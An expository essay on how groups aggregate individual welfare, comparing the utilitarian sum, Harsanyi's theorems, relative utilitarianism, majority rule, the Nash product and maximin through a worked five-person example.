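Edgeworth thought that psychology could supply the common unit. In 1834 Ernst Weber had found that people notice a change in a stimulus, such as a weight in the hand, only when the change exceeds a certain proportion of the original. Edgeworth applied this to pleasure in 1879, proposing that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". If one pleasure is three times as many perceptible steps above zero as another, one person's enjoyment of the first counts as much as three people's enjoyment of the second. He offered this as a practical axiom that would not survive "metaphysical subtleties", and compared it to relying on probabilities without settling what a probability is.

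Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, revived the proposal and gave it a proof. They begin with an example from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with no sugar and one with a single grain, or between one grain and two, and so on up. If indifference carried over from each pair to the next, people would not care how much sugar was in their coffee. Since they do care, a realistic model needs a threshold. Person i prefers x to y exactly when

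ui(x) − ui(y) > δi

where δi is her just-noticeable difference. Counting these steps gives her scale a natural unit, and one that an experimenter could in principle measure.

The proof then needs a condition that Argenziano and Gilboa call Consistency. When two allocations differ only in what one person gets, society should prefer one to the other exactly when that person does. Society has a threshold of its own, which we can set at 1. Now raise person i's utility by exactly δi and leave everyone else alone. She does not notice, so society's score can rise by at most 1. Raise it by slightly more than δi and she does notice, so society's score must rise by more than 1. If the score changes smoothly, a rise of exactly δi must therefore be worth exactly 1, whoever i is. For allocations that lie whole numbers of noticeable steps apart, society must rank by

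W = u1/δ1 + u2/δ2 + ... + un/δn

apart from a constant. If the first four people in our table notice a change of one unit and the fifth notices a change of half a unit, we have to divide her numbers by a half. That doubles them, and B wins.

Consistency requires society to be as sensitive as each person to changes in that person's life. Because society has only one threshold, everyone's smallest noticeable change must count the same. Someone who distinguishes noticing a difference from caring about it has little reason to accept this. For example, a person may be able to tell twenty shades of blue apart without much minding which one is on the wall.

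The method favours sensitive people, which is sometimes what we want. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine two colleagues, one of whom uses a wheelchair, competing for the only parking space by their office. Climbing two steps is below the threshold for the colleague who can walk and well above it for the other, so the wheelchair user gets the space. But they also imagine dividing a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a layperson. The connoisseur gets the fine bottle because she perceives many gradations of quality between the two, probably because she has already been lucky enough to drink a lot of good wine. They suggest a model with several periods might give the layperson the fine bottle so that he could learn to appreciate it, but leave that model for future research.

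Edgeworth believed that capacity for pleasure generally rises with a being's place "in the scale of evolution", and that the most advanced people should therefore advance the most. He made an exception for famine, when he thought people should have equal shares even if their capacities differ, because no amount of refined pleasure can make up for extreme privation. But he had not measured any of these capacities, and the Brahmin could have used the same argument.

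### Giving everyone the same range

Another approach gives everyone's scale the same length instead of trying to find out how much each person feels. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, take the utilities that people reveal in choices between lotteries, set each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1, and add up the results. For the first three people in our table, C is worst at 7 and D is best at 11, so A scores (10 − 7) ÷ (11 − 7) = 0.75. A scores 1 for the fourth person and 1/7 for the fifth, so its total is about 3.39.

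A similar method rescales each person's numbers so that every person's set has the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. The table below gives the totals under both methods, with each person's average set to zero in the last row.

| Unit | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 41 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Fifth person's numbers doubled | 42 | 44 | 42 | 33 |
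| Everyone scaled from 0 to 1 | 3.39 | 2.41 | 1.70 | 3.00 |
| Everyone scaled to equal variance | 2.07 | −0.61 | −2.44 | 0.98 |

A stays first under both kinds of scaling, but D moves from last place to second. D is the favourite of the first three people, whose utilities run only from 7 to 11. Scaling makes their 4-unit range count as much as the fourth person's 10-unit range, although he has far more to lose. Both methods treat everyone as having the same amount at stake, so they favour people who have little at stake.

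Scaling everyone's welfare from 0 to 1 and setting every variance to 1 differ in how they treat the options between best and worst. Suppose there are ten policies, and one person finds nine of them equally good and one bad, while another finds five good and five bad. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gap between good and bad is 1 for both people. With every variance set to 1, the gap is about 3.3 for the first person and 2 for the second. Equal variance therefore gives extra weight to people who object to only one policy.

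Scaling also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose a policy E is added that would give the five people 7, 7, 7, 18 and 0. E comes last on the scale from 0 to 1, with a total of 1. But E is now the fourth person's best option, at 18, so his score for A drops from 1 to 10/18 and A's total falls to about 2.95. D's total is still 3, so D now wins, though it has the smallest total on the original numbers and nobody's opinion of A or D has changed.

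This breaks Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens accept this, citing the argument that we can tell whether one person prefers x to y more strongly than another does only by seeing how both compare x and y with other things. They weaken Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the group's ranking respond to the strength of preferences, and prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies the weakened set. Karni and Weymark derive the same rule by requiring impartiality between two people who have opposite preferences of equal strength when everyone else is indifferent. Their notion of equal strength is contestable because it means equal as a share of each person's own range. A group can stop new proposals from changing the result by scaling preferences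 over a fixed list of conceivable options, but someone has to decide what goes on that list.

### Reported numbers and money

The example so far has used the members' true utilities. When a group has to ask its members for these numbers, each member has a reason to misreport them. If the fifth person says that B is worth 10 to her instead of 6, B's total rises to 42, B beats A, and her real utility goes from 1 to 6. The others can respond by inflating their numbers for A, and if the numbers have no upper limit, the result will depend on who exaggerates most.

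Scaling scores from 0 to 1 limits exaggeration but does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. The first person truly scores A at 0.75 and D at 1. If she reports 0 for A, A's total falls to 2.64 and D wins with 3. She gains one unit of real utility, and the fourth person loses ten. If the fifth person expects this, she can raise A's total to 3.50 by reporting 1 for A instead of 1/7. The totals then depend more on how well people have guessed each other's tactics than on their welfare.

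Argenziano and Gilboa argue that just-noticeable differences are harder to fake. People can pretend to be less sensitive than they are, but that lowers their weight, and they cannot pass a test of fine discrimination without the ability. This is right where a test exists, as it does for telling two weights apart, but it is much less clear what the test would be for a housing policy. They also suggest that a planner should ignore what people report and ascribe utilities to them, much as governments do when they tax the rich at higher rates or treat the sick. That removes the reward for exaggerating, but the result then depends on the planner's judgement.

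A group could instead charge people for influence, so that claiming a strong preference costs money. In a manuscript that Quinn cites, Bentham called money the only exact measure that many pleasures and pains allow. But a pound matters less to someone who has many. Suppose that utility is the square root of income, as assumed earlier, and that a policy would give two people half a unit of utility each. The one with £100 would pay up to £9.75 for it, since that lowers her utility from 10 to 9.5. The one with £10,000 would pay up to £99.75. Adding up their offers gives the richer person about ten times the weight for the same gain in welfare.

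Markets weight people in a similar way. The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that any competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which people have larger weights when an extra pound adds less to their utility. Argenziano and Gilboa work out a case in which utility rises with the logarithm of what people have, as Weber's law suggests, and everyone is equally sensitive to some good such as savings. The weights are then proportional to people's holdings of that good, so someone with a hundred times the savings has a hundred times the weight, which they call "one dollar one vote". They attribute the inequality to what people owned before trading rather than to trade itself, but trade does not correct it. Some economists use Negishi's weights deliberately when they assess climate policy, because equal weights would imply that wealth should be transferred immediately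 from rich regions to poor ones, regardless of climate change.

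## Arguments that single out the sum

A group that can compare its members' gains and losses still needs a reason to add them up rather than multiply them or look only at whoever is worst off. Bentham gave no argument for adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Sidgwick and the twentieth-century philosopher Richard Hare also took it for granted, though all three argued for utilitarianism in other ways. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk credit John Harsanyi with supplying the missing arguments. Harsanyi began his 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by admitting that the "naïve concept" of welfare as a sum of intuitively measurable utilities had not withstood economists' criticism. He tried to rebuild it from the theory of choice under risk.

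### The impartial observer

In the first of his two arguments, published in 1953, Harsanyi imagined someone who has to rank policies for a group without knowing which member she will be. She thinks she has an equal chance of being each of them, and she would take on that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi held that her ranking is a moral judgement, because her position forces her to give everyone's interests the same weight.

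He assumed that she chooses as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory says a rational person does, by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. With n people, each position has a probability of 1/n, so a policy is worth

u1/n + u2/n + ... + un/n = W/n

to her. Since that is the group's average utility, she picks A from the table of five people and four policies, accepting one chance in five of ending up with a utility of 1.

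The argument also needs a link between what she would want as the fifth person and what the fifth person wants. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states this link as a Principle of Acceptance, under which an observer who is certain to be a particular person ranks lotteries exactly as that person does. This settles the gaps within each person's scale, but the exchange rate between scales comes from the observer's own preferences between, say, being the first person under B and being the fifth person under C. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, points out that all the comparisons then come from one person's point of view. We need to know why her view has authority, or why every observer would share it. The economist Elisha Pazner showed that if observers differ and we combine their views under conditions like Arrow's,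 one observer dictates the result.

Rawls also thought that people should choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be, but he did not let them assume an equal chance of being anyone. He argued that they would have no basis for any probabilities, and that too much is at stake, since they are settling the terms of their whole lives. They would therefore choose the option with the highest minimum, which is C in the table. Harsanyi replied in 1975 that nobody could live by such a rule. Someone in New York choosing between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to take the dull one, because the flight to Chicago might crash.

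The example works against ignoring probabilities in general, but Rawls was writing about a single choice of basic institutions, and in that case it is fair to ask where the equal probabilities come from. His other worry, that the gamble is too dangerous, has less force once we remember how von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility. A person who would rather have 7 for certain than four chances in five of 10 and one in five of 1 has shown that these numbers are not her utilities. The bottom outcome would have to be worth less than −5 to her, because only then does the gamble average less than 7. Her fear of the worst case is already in the numbers. (Rawls had a further objection, that adding utilities ignores the separateness of persons, which does not depend on probabilities.)

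### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, from 1955, concerns a group that ranks lotteries, and it does not require anyone to imagine being somebody else. A lottery gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one outcome. The argument has three conditions.

1. Each member's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
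2. The group's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking without sudden jumps. They also require independence, which means that someone who is indifferent between two prizes must remain indifferent when one replaces the other inside a larger lottery. Anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some set of utilities.

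Harsanyi's theorem states that under these conditions the group's utility must be

W = a1 × u1 + a2 × u2 + ... + an × un + b

where the weights a1 to an and the constant b are fixed numbers. This is a surprising result, because none of the conditions mentions adding one person's utility to another's.

The proof is short for two people, Ann and Ben. Pick some outcome and set its utility at 0 for Ann, for Ben and for the group. Suppose that outcome x gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and that outcome y gives Ann 0 and Ben 1. Let a1 and a2 be the group's utilities for x and y. The question is how the group must value an outcome z that gives both of them 1. Compare two tosses of a fair coin:

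- Toss one leads to z on heads and to the zero outcome on tails.
- Toss two leads to x on heads and to y on tails.

Ann and Ben each have an expected utility of ½ from either toss. Both are indifferent, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility is ½ × W(z) from toss one and ½ × a1 + ½ × a2 from toss two, so W(z) = a1 + a2.

The same method works for an outcome that gives Ann s and Ben t, both positive. One lottery gives that outcome with probability 1/(1 + s + t) and zero otherwise. The other gives x with probability s/(1 + s + t), y with probability t/(1 + s + t), and zero otherwise. Ann and Ben are again indifferent, and equating the group's expected utilities gives W = a1 × s + a2 × t. Negative utilities only require moving x or y from one lottery to the other.

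So far the weights could be anything. A group that wanted Ann to do well and Ben to do badly, with W = u1 − u2, would meet all three conditions. To make the weights positive, we have to strengthen the third condition to strong Pareto, under which the group prefers the first lottery if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the second. For the weights to be unique, there must also be options that matter to one person and leave everyone else indifferent, as x and y do when we compare them with the zero outcome. If a third person's utility always equals Ann's plus Ben's, for example, then u1 + u2 and 2 × u1 + 2 × u2 − u3 are equal, though the second formula seems to count the third person negatively. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) gives an example of this kind.

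Making the weights equal is harder, because the theorem uses no interpersonal comparisons. Doubling all of Ben's numbers and halving his weight leaves the ranking the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we fix the units. If we can compare people's units, the weights become equal under a further condition called anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same when two people swap utilities. Without anonymity, any of the four policies in the table can come first under some set of positive weights. Even D comes first if the first three people have enough weight.

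Greaves accepts that Harsanyi claimed too much here and proved a weighted sum at most. Fleurbaey and Mongin concede that unequal weights are a weakness from a utilitarian's point of view, but they consider the measurement of individual utility the decisive step. For the five people in the table, the weights matter just as much as that measurement.

### Fair chances and equal results

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second condition in 1967. Suppose a group has one indivisible dose of a medicine, and Ann and Ben have equal claims to it. Giving it to Ann is outcome x, giving it to Ben is outcome y, and the weights are equal, so the group is indifferent between x and y. By independence, tossing a coin between x and y is as good as tossing a coin between x and x, which means giving the dose to Ann. x, y and the coin toss between them all score 1. But many people think the coin toss is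 better than giving the dose to Ann, because it gives Ben a chance.

Public practice gives Diamond some support. Manski distinguishes equal treatment *ex ante*, where everyone faces the same probabilities, from equal treatment *ex post*, where everyone gets the same thing. He finds that democracies usually insist on *ex post* equality (people with the same income and deductions pay the same tax), but accept *ex ante* equality in jury service, random tax audits and the Vietnam draft lottery. The group can't give Ann and Ben the same result with one dose, so it can equalise only their chances.

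One reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. If being passed over is worse for Ben than losing a fair toss, his utility should reflect that. If it is −0.2 instead of 0 when he is passed over, giving Ann the dose outright scores 0.8 and the toss scores 1, so preferring the toss is consistent with the theorem. The philosopher John Broome has defended a reply like this. The danger is that a defender could explain away any breach of the axiom by redescribing the outcomes. In this case the new description has independent support, since people do resent being denied a chance.

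Another reply is that Diamond's group could never hand over the dose. If the coin picks Ann, the group must either give her the dose or toss again, but it has said it prefers tossing to simply giving her the dose. The economist Mark Machina answered in 1989 that a group can remember the first toss and recognise that Ben has had his chance. This is sensible, but it makes the history of a choice part of what the group values, much as Broome's reply does. Diamond's example is therefore strongest if fairness matters even when it makes nobody's life better or worse.

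The third condition conflicts with a concern for equal results. In the proof, toss one gives Ann and Ben either 1 each or 0 each, while toss two gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other. Because Ann and Ben are each indifferent between the tosses, the theorem requires the group to be indifferent too, but someone who values equality will prefer toss one.

The conflict is sharper if the alternative to toss two is a certain 0.45 each. Ann and Ben both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each, so strong Pareto requires the group to choose it. Suppose the group thinks that 0.45 each is better than 1 for one person and 0 for the other. It then knows before the toss that it will wish it had chosen the equal division, whichever way the coin lands. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that a group should decide as it would with full information, which here means dividing equally. A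 utilitarian can answer that this denies both people the gamble they want. Which side is right depends on how much equality matters in itself. Someone who thinks it matters a great deal has a reason to reject one of the theorem's conditions, so the theorem cannot be used to refute them.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection. They accepted the mathematics but denied that it had much to do with utilitarianism, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers describe which gambles people take. Sen complained that Harsanyi's results contain "no independent concept of individual utilities" for the group to add up, and concluded that they establish a good deal less than classical utilitarians had claimed.

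Suppose the numbers in the table measure welfare in Bentham's sense, and that all five people are cautious about their own welfare, so each ranks gambles by the expected square root of that welfare. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the square roots. With equal weights, the group's scores are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 41 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Sum of the square roots of welfare | 13.65 | 13.76 | 13.23 | 9.95 |

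A does better in the first row, and B does better in the second. A group that followed Harsanyi would give extra weight to people with little welfare, as many critics of the sum have wanted.

Weymark added that calling the formula a sum depends on a convention, because nothing in the preferences themselves makes one set of numbers the right one. We could represent the same preferences by the squares of Harsanyi's numbers, provided none is negative. The group would rank everything as before, but its formula would now add up the square roots of the new numbers.

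Harsanyi answered Sen that refusing to call these utilities welfare, while still using them to choose policies, was a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi plainly missed Sen's point but was right in a way he did not explain. She compares "welfare" with "big". We all agree on which of two cubic packages is bigger, but ordinary usage does not settle whether "twice as big" refers to the length of the sides, the area of the faces or the volume. Greaves argues that "well-being" was similarly indefinite before the 1940s. People agreed roughly on which lives were better, but had no settled meaning for how much better. Harsanyi gave the word a precise meaning that did not conflict with earlier usage, and proved that a weighted form of utilitarianism is true in that sense if his conditions hold. In her view, whether his numbers are *really* welfare is a question about words.

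This is persuasive for Bentham, who never said how to measure intensity, but less so for Edgeworth, who defined a unit, the just-perceivable increment of pleasure, that has nothing to do with gambling. Greaves grants that the critics would be right if "well-being" had definitely meant something like a count of distinguishable states of pleasure. She replies that such a count may be a poor guide to how much a change matters. That is a good reason to prefer Harsanyi's measure, but his theorem still does not prove Edgeworth's doctrine. The choice between A and B in the last table is also more than a matter of wording, because the fifth person gets 1 under A and 6 under B whatever we call the numbers.

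Fleurbaey and Mongin try to meet Sen on his own terms. They begin with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes in the classical way, by adding up welfare levels w1, w2 and so on that have nothing to do with risk. They then assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. By his theorem, her extended ranking must also follow a weighted sum of the utilities that describe people's choices between gambles. She now has two sums that rank all certain outcomes the same way. For two people this means that

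f(w1 + w2) = f1(w1) + f2(w2)

where f1 and f2 convert each person's welfare into weighted utility, and f converts total welfare into the group's utility. If welfare levels can vary independently and the functions have no jumps, the only solutions are straight lines. The utilities therefore measure welfare after all, up to a choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare in the classical sense.

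The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about lotteries. That assumption cannot hold for the cautious people in the last table, because the square root of their welfare is not a linear function of their welfare. A classical utilitarian dealing with such people would have to give up either expected utility for the group or Pareto indifference. Fleurbaey and Mongin think no utilitarian would reject these conditions as irrelevant. They may be right, but then their result shows what a utilitarian has to believe about people's attitudes to risk, and those beliefs could be false. Greaves rejects their approach for the opposite reason, because she doubts that w1 and w2 refer to anything definite until someone says how to measure them.

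### The sum without risk

Other arguments, which do not involve lotteries, start from what a group can know about its members' welfare and work out which rules are possible. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) set out the first step in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Suppose that a rule must work for every possible list of utilities, that it treats two options as equally good when each person is equally well off under both, and that its ranking of two options does not depend on people's utilities for any other option (a form of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, adapted to utilities). If there are at least three options, the rule can then use no information except the utilities.

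In 1977 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved that three more conditions lead to the sum: anonymity, strong Pareto and cardinal unit comparability. Under the last condition, the group can compare gains and losses across people but not levels of welfare, so adding a constant to one person's utilities for every option leaves the ranking unchanged.

The reasoning behind the proof works directly on policies A and B in the table.

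1. A gives 10, 10, 10, 10, 1 and B gives 8, 8, 8, 8, 6. Subtract 8 from each of the first four people's utilities under both policies, and 1 from the fifth person's. A becomes 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 and B becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 5.
2. By anonymity, we can rearrange A's numbers as 0, 2, 2, 2, 2. Subtract 2 from the fifth person's utility under both policies. A becomes 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 and B becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.
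3. Do the same again. A becomes 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 and B becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.
4. Rearrange A once more, as 0, 0, 0, 2, 2. Nobody now does worse under A than under B, and two people do better. By strong Pareto, A is better.

Each step cancels one person's gain against another's equal loss, leaving A's advantage of 3 in the total. The same steps reduce any two options with equal totals to identical lists, so the group must be indifferent between them.

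These results show that the conclusion depends heavily on what the group may compare. The third row is the 1977 theorem, and the other three appear in Blackorby and Bossert's survey.

| What the group can compare across people | Other conditions | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weak Pareto, continuity | One named person's utility decides |
| Levels only | Anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity | The utility at one fixed rank decides, as in maximin |
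| Gains and losses only | Anonymity, strong Pareto | The sum |
| Levels, gains and losses | Anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity, separability (for three or more people) | The sum |

Weak Pareto covers only cases where everybody gains. Continuity means that small changes in utility do not cause large changes in the ranking. Separability means that people who fare the same under both options do not affect which one is better.

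The third row supports the sum less strongly than it seems to. A group that cannot tell whether one person is worse off than another cannot give priority to the worst off, so it can only use a rule that compares gains. But we can often tell who is worse off, and if the group knows that the fifth person is worst off under A and ignores this, it has made a moral choice that the theorem does not justify.

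The result in the fourth row, which Eric Maskin proved in 1978, avoids this problem by allowing comparisons of level, but it relies on separability. An egalitarian can object that whether giving Ann more is good may depend on how well off everyone else is, including people the choice does not affect. The result also depends on continuity. If we replace continuity with a mild condition against favouring inequality, one other kind of rule survives, leximin, which follows maximin and settles ties by looking at the next worst-off person.

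Maskin's theorem also assumes that multiplying everyone's utilities by the same number changes nothing. (The 1977 theorem does not need this, since the steps shown above only subtract constants and rearrange numbers.) Without the assumption, other rules satisfy Maskin's remaining conditions. One of them, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, scores an option by

W = −(e^(−γu1) + e^(−γu2) + ... + e^(−γun))

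where a larger γ gives more priority to people with low utility. With γ = 0.05 this rule picks A from the table. If we double everyone's numbers and keep γ the same, it picks B. Someone who thinks that the units are arbitrary will reject a rule that behaves like this. Someone who thinks that a utility of 1 describes a definite and terrible condition has no such reason to reject it.

### When members disagree about the facts

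Harsanyi's lotteries all have known probabilities, but members of real groups often disagree about what a policy will do. In 1995 Philippe Mongin showed that the theorem no longer holds when they disagree. He let each member have her own probabilities and utilities, and required the group to maximise expected utility with some probabilities of its own.

An example with two people shows the difficulty. Suppose a policy leads to outcome x if it rains and outcome y if it does not. Ann thinks the probability of rain is p1, Ben thinks it is p2, and the group uses q. If the group follows a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities, with weights a1 for Ann and a2 for Ben, Ann's utility for x is multiplied by a1 × p1 and Ben's by a2 × p2. If the group maximises expected utility with its own probability, the same two utilities must be multiplied by a1 × q and a2 × q. Both can hold only if p1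 = q = p2, or if one of the weights is zero. When members differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, the group can satisfy all the conditions only by adopting one member's preferences, and strong Pareto rules out even that.

The Pareto conditions are the natural ones to relax, because people can agree on a policy for contradictory reasons. Suppose a reservoir will raise Ann's welfare by 10 and lower Ben's by 12 if the coming years are wet, and will lower Ann's by 12 and raise Ben's by 10 if they are dry. Ann is 80 per cent sure of wet years, and Ben is 80 per cent sure of dry ones. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so both vote for the reservoir, even though it will lower total welfare by 2 in either case.

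Greaves reports Mongin and d'Aspremont's argument that individuals are sovereign over their tastes, but their beliefs about facts do not deserve the same deference. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler turned a similar idea into a theorem in 2004. They applied the Pareto condition only where members agree on the relevant probabilities, and showed that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. For the reservoir, every such average gives a loss of 2, so the group turns it down.

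This preserves the sum, but the members must provide more information. If the fifth person in the table reports a 1 for policy A, she may be describing how badly she would fare if A works as everyone expects, or she may be predicting that it will fail. The group should add the first kind of judgement to everyone else's and check the second against the evidence. It can't do either with only one number from her, so it needs to ask separately what she expects to happen and how good or bad each possible result would be for her.

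## The sum beside majority rule, the Nash product and maximin

Once a group has separated its members' forecasts from their welfare and has utilities it trusts, it still has to choose a rule for combining those utilities. In the example of five people and four policies, each of the four rules leads to a different policy.

| Policy | Utilities | Majority contests won | Sum | Product | Lowest utility |
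|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10, 10, 1 | 2 | 41 | 10,000 | 1 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 8, 6 | 1 | 38 | 24,576 | 6 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0 | 35 | 16,807 | 7 |
| D | 11, 11, 11, 0, 0 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The product column is the Nash product with everyone's fallback at zero.

### Why the rules disagree

Majority rule picks D because three of the five people like it best, so it wins every vote. Those three each gain only 1 from D compared with A, while the fourth person falls from 10 to 0. D would still win if their gain were a thousandth of a unit. The full majority order is D, A, B, C, even though D has the smallest total.

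The sum ranks A above B because four people gain 2 each and the fifth loses 5. It would still rank A higher as long as her loss was less than 8.

The Nash product responds to proportional changes. Moving from A to B cuts the utility of each of the first four people by a fifth, which multiplies the product by 0.8 four times, or by about 0.41. It also multiplies the fifth person's utility by six, so the product rises to about 2.46 times its value under A. Moving from B to C cuts the utility of each of the first four by an eighth and raises the fifth person's only from 6 to 7, so the product falls by almost a third. D scores zero because two people have zero utility, and no gain to the others could change that.

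This protection for the fifth person depends on the fallback. Suppose the first four could secure a utility of 6 each if talks failed, while she would still get nothing. D is then ruled out because it leaves the fourth person below his fallback. The product is 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 1 = 256 for A, 96 for B and 7 for C, so the rule now picks A, the worst of the three for her. People who can do well without an agreement get more out of one. This is plausible as a description of bargaining, but it is doubtful that a fair rule should work this way.

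Maximin picks C, where the lowest utility is 7. Compared with B, four people lose 1 unit each so that the fifth can gain 1. Maximin would still pick C if it gave everyone only 6.01, because the lowest utility in B is 6. Each of the four would then lose almost 2 units so that the fifth could gain 0.01. d'Aspremont and Gevers report this as the standard complaint against maximin, that the slightest gain to the worst-off person overrides very large losses to everyone else.

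### What each rule needs to know

A group that has only its members' rankings can't use the sum, and it cannot do very well with any other rule either. Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1951. He asked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the members happen to have.
- The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if it puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z.
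- If everyone prefers x to y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank x and y.

With three or more options, the only rules that meet all four conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the strict preferences of one particular member.

Majority rule can produce inconsistent group preferences. Suppose Ann ranks three options x, y, z, Ben ranks them y, z, x, and Cleo ranks them z, x, y. Ann and Cleo outvote Ben to put x above y, and Ann and Ben outvote Cleo to put y above z. But Ben and Cleo outvote Ann to put z above x, so the group's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. This group has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other in pairwise votes, as D does in the table.

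The sum cannot produce a cycle, because it ranks options by numerical totals. It also meets Arrow's other conditions once we restate them for utilities, and it has no dictator. It escapes the theorem by using information that Arrow's framework excludes. If the fourth person's utility under A were 1 instead of 10, he would still prefer A to D, so a vote between the two would have the same result. But A's total would fall to 32, below D's 33. No rule that starts from rankings can reflect this change.

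As the table of informational assumptions in the previous section showed, a group that has everyone's utilities but cannot compare them across people is still left with a dictator. The Nash product avoids a dictator without comparing either gains or levels across people. If we double all the fifth person's numbers, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. The Nash product does not need these comparisons because it measures each person's gains from the fallback, a further outcome that Arrow's last condition would forbid the group to consult when it ranks A against B.

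Doubling her numbers changes the sum's selection from A to B. Maximin also moves to B, because she now has 12 there and the lowest utility is the 8 that the other four have. If one of her units really is worth two of anybody else's, the sum, maximin and the Nash product all select B, and only majority rule still selects D.

Majority rule suits some purposes much better than others because it needs so little information. d'Aspremont and Gevers distinguish a political decision, where a group must take its members' preferences as given and expect some members to misreport theirs, from the judgement of an observer who wants to know which outcome is better. They criticise majority rule as a guide for the observer with the example of three selfish people who have an equal claim to a cake. If one has 20 per cent and the other two have 40 each, a majority will prefer a split of 10, 45 and 45, and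 then one of 0, 50 and 50. With the square-root utilities used earlier, total welfare falls at both steps, from 17.1 to 16.6 and then to 14.1. d'Aspremont and Gevers see no inconsistency in supporting a voting procedure while objecting morally to a law it produces.

### One formula for three of the rules

The sum, the Nash product and maximin are all special cases of a formula that economists use to express how much priority a group gives to people who are badly off:

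W = u1^(1−r)/(1−r) + u2^(1−r)/(1−r) + ... + un^(1−r)/(1−r)

The number r is zero or more, and at r = 0 the formula is the sum. At r = 1 it would divide by zero, so economists use the logarithm of each utility instead. Adding logarithms ranks options in the same way as multiplying utilities. As r grows, the worst-off person counts for more until the ranking agrees with maximin. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) omits the division by 1 − r. In that form the formula works only for r below 1, since a negative power turns large utilities into small numbers. Majority rule is not in this family because it doesn't give each option a score of its own.

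This formula multiplies a small gain in utility by u^(−r), where u is the utility the person already has. The table compares a person with a utility of 1 to a person with a utility of 10.

| r | Weight of a small gain at 1, relative to one at 10 | Policy chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the sum) | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | about 3.2 | B |
| 1 (the Nash product) | 10 | B |
| 2 | 100 | B |
| 9 | 1 billion | B |
| 10 | 10 billion | C |

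B overtakes A when r reaches about 0.43. At r = 0.5 the formula ranks policies by the sum of the square roots of people's utilities, which put B narrowly ahead of A in the previous section. C does not overtake B until r is between 9 and 10. So a group needs only a modest concern for the badly off to abandon A, but it must give them something close to absolute priority to choose C. Someone can therefore reject the sum because of what A does to the fifth person and still be far from accepting maximin.

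Unlike the sum, these intermediate rules depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. If we add 10 to everyone's utility under every policy and keep r at 0.5, the square roots add up to 21.2 for A and 20.97 for B, and the group goes back to A. Somebody therefore has to say what a utility of zero represents, because it now matters how far above zero the fifth person's 1 is.

An exponential family of rules also runs from the sum to maximin, but it does not include the Nash product. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (Rigobon, 2023) uses a formula from this family, related to the Kolm–Pollak rule in the previous section, to decide how a prediction model should distribute its errors among the people it makes predictions about.

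### The axioms that divide the sum from maximin

Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos show that Bentham's and Rawls's rules, usually presented as opposites, satisfy four of the same axioms. Both always select at least one option (Nonemptiness), and neither depends on which person has which utilities (Anonymity). If some option is everybody's favourite, both select only such options (Unanimity). If either rule selects an option throughout a sequence of utilities that approaches a limit, it also selects that option at the limit (Continuity).

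A fifth axiom separates them. It concerns a group whose utilities depend on a chance event, such as the weather in the example of Jeremy and John, who have to work in either a laboratory or a café. Suppose their rule selects the laboratory if it is sunny and also if it rains. It seems that they should be able to settle on the laboratory before they know the weather. How they describe their situation at that point depends on what they know:

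- If they have a reliable forecast, each of them can work out his expected utility in each place. Objective Expected Consistency requires the rule to select the laboratory for these expected utilities too.
- If they have no idea what the weather will do, each can assume the worst, and take the lower of his two utilities for each place. Minimum Consistency requires the rule to select the laboratory for these worst-case utilities.

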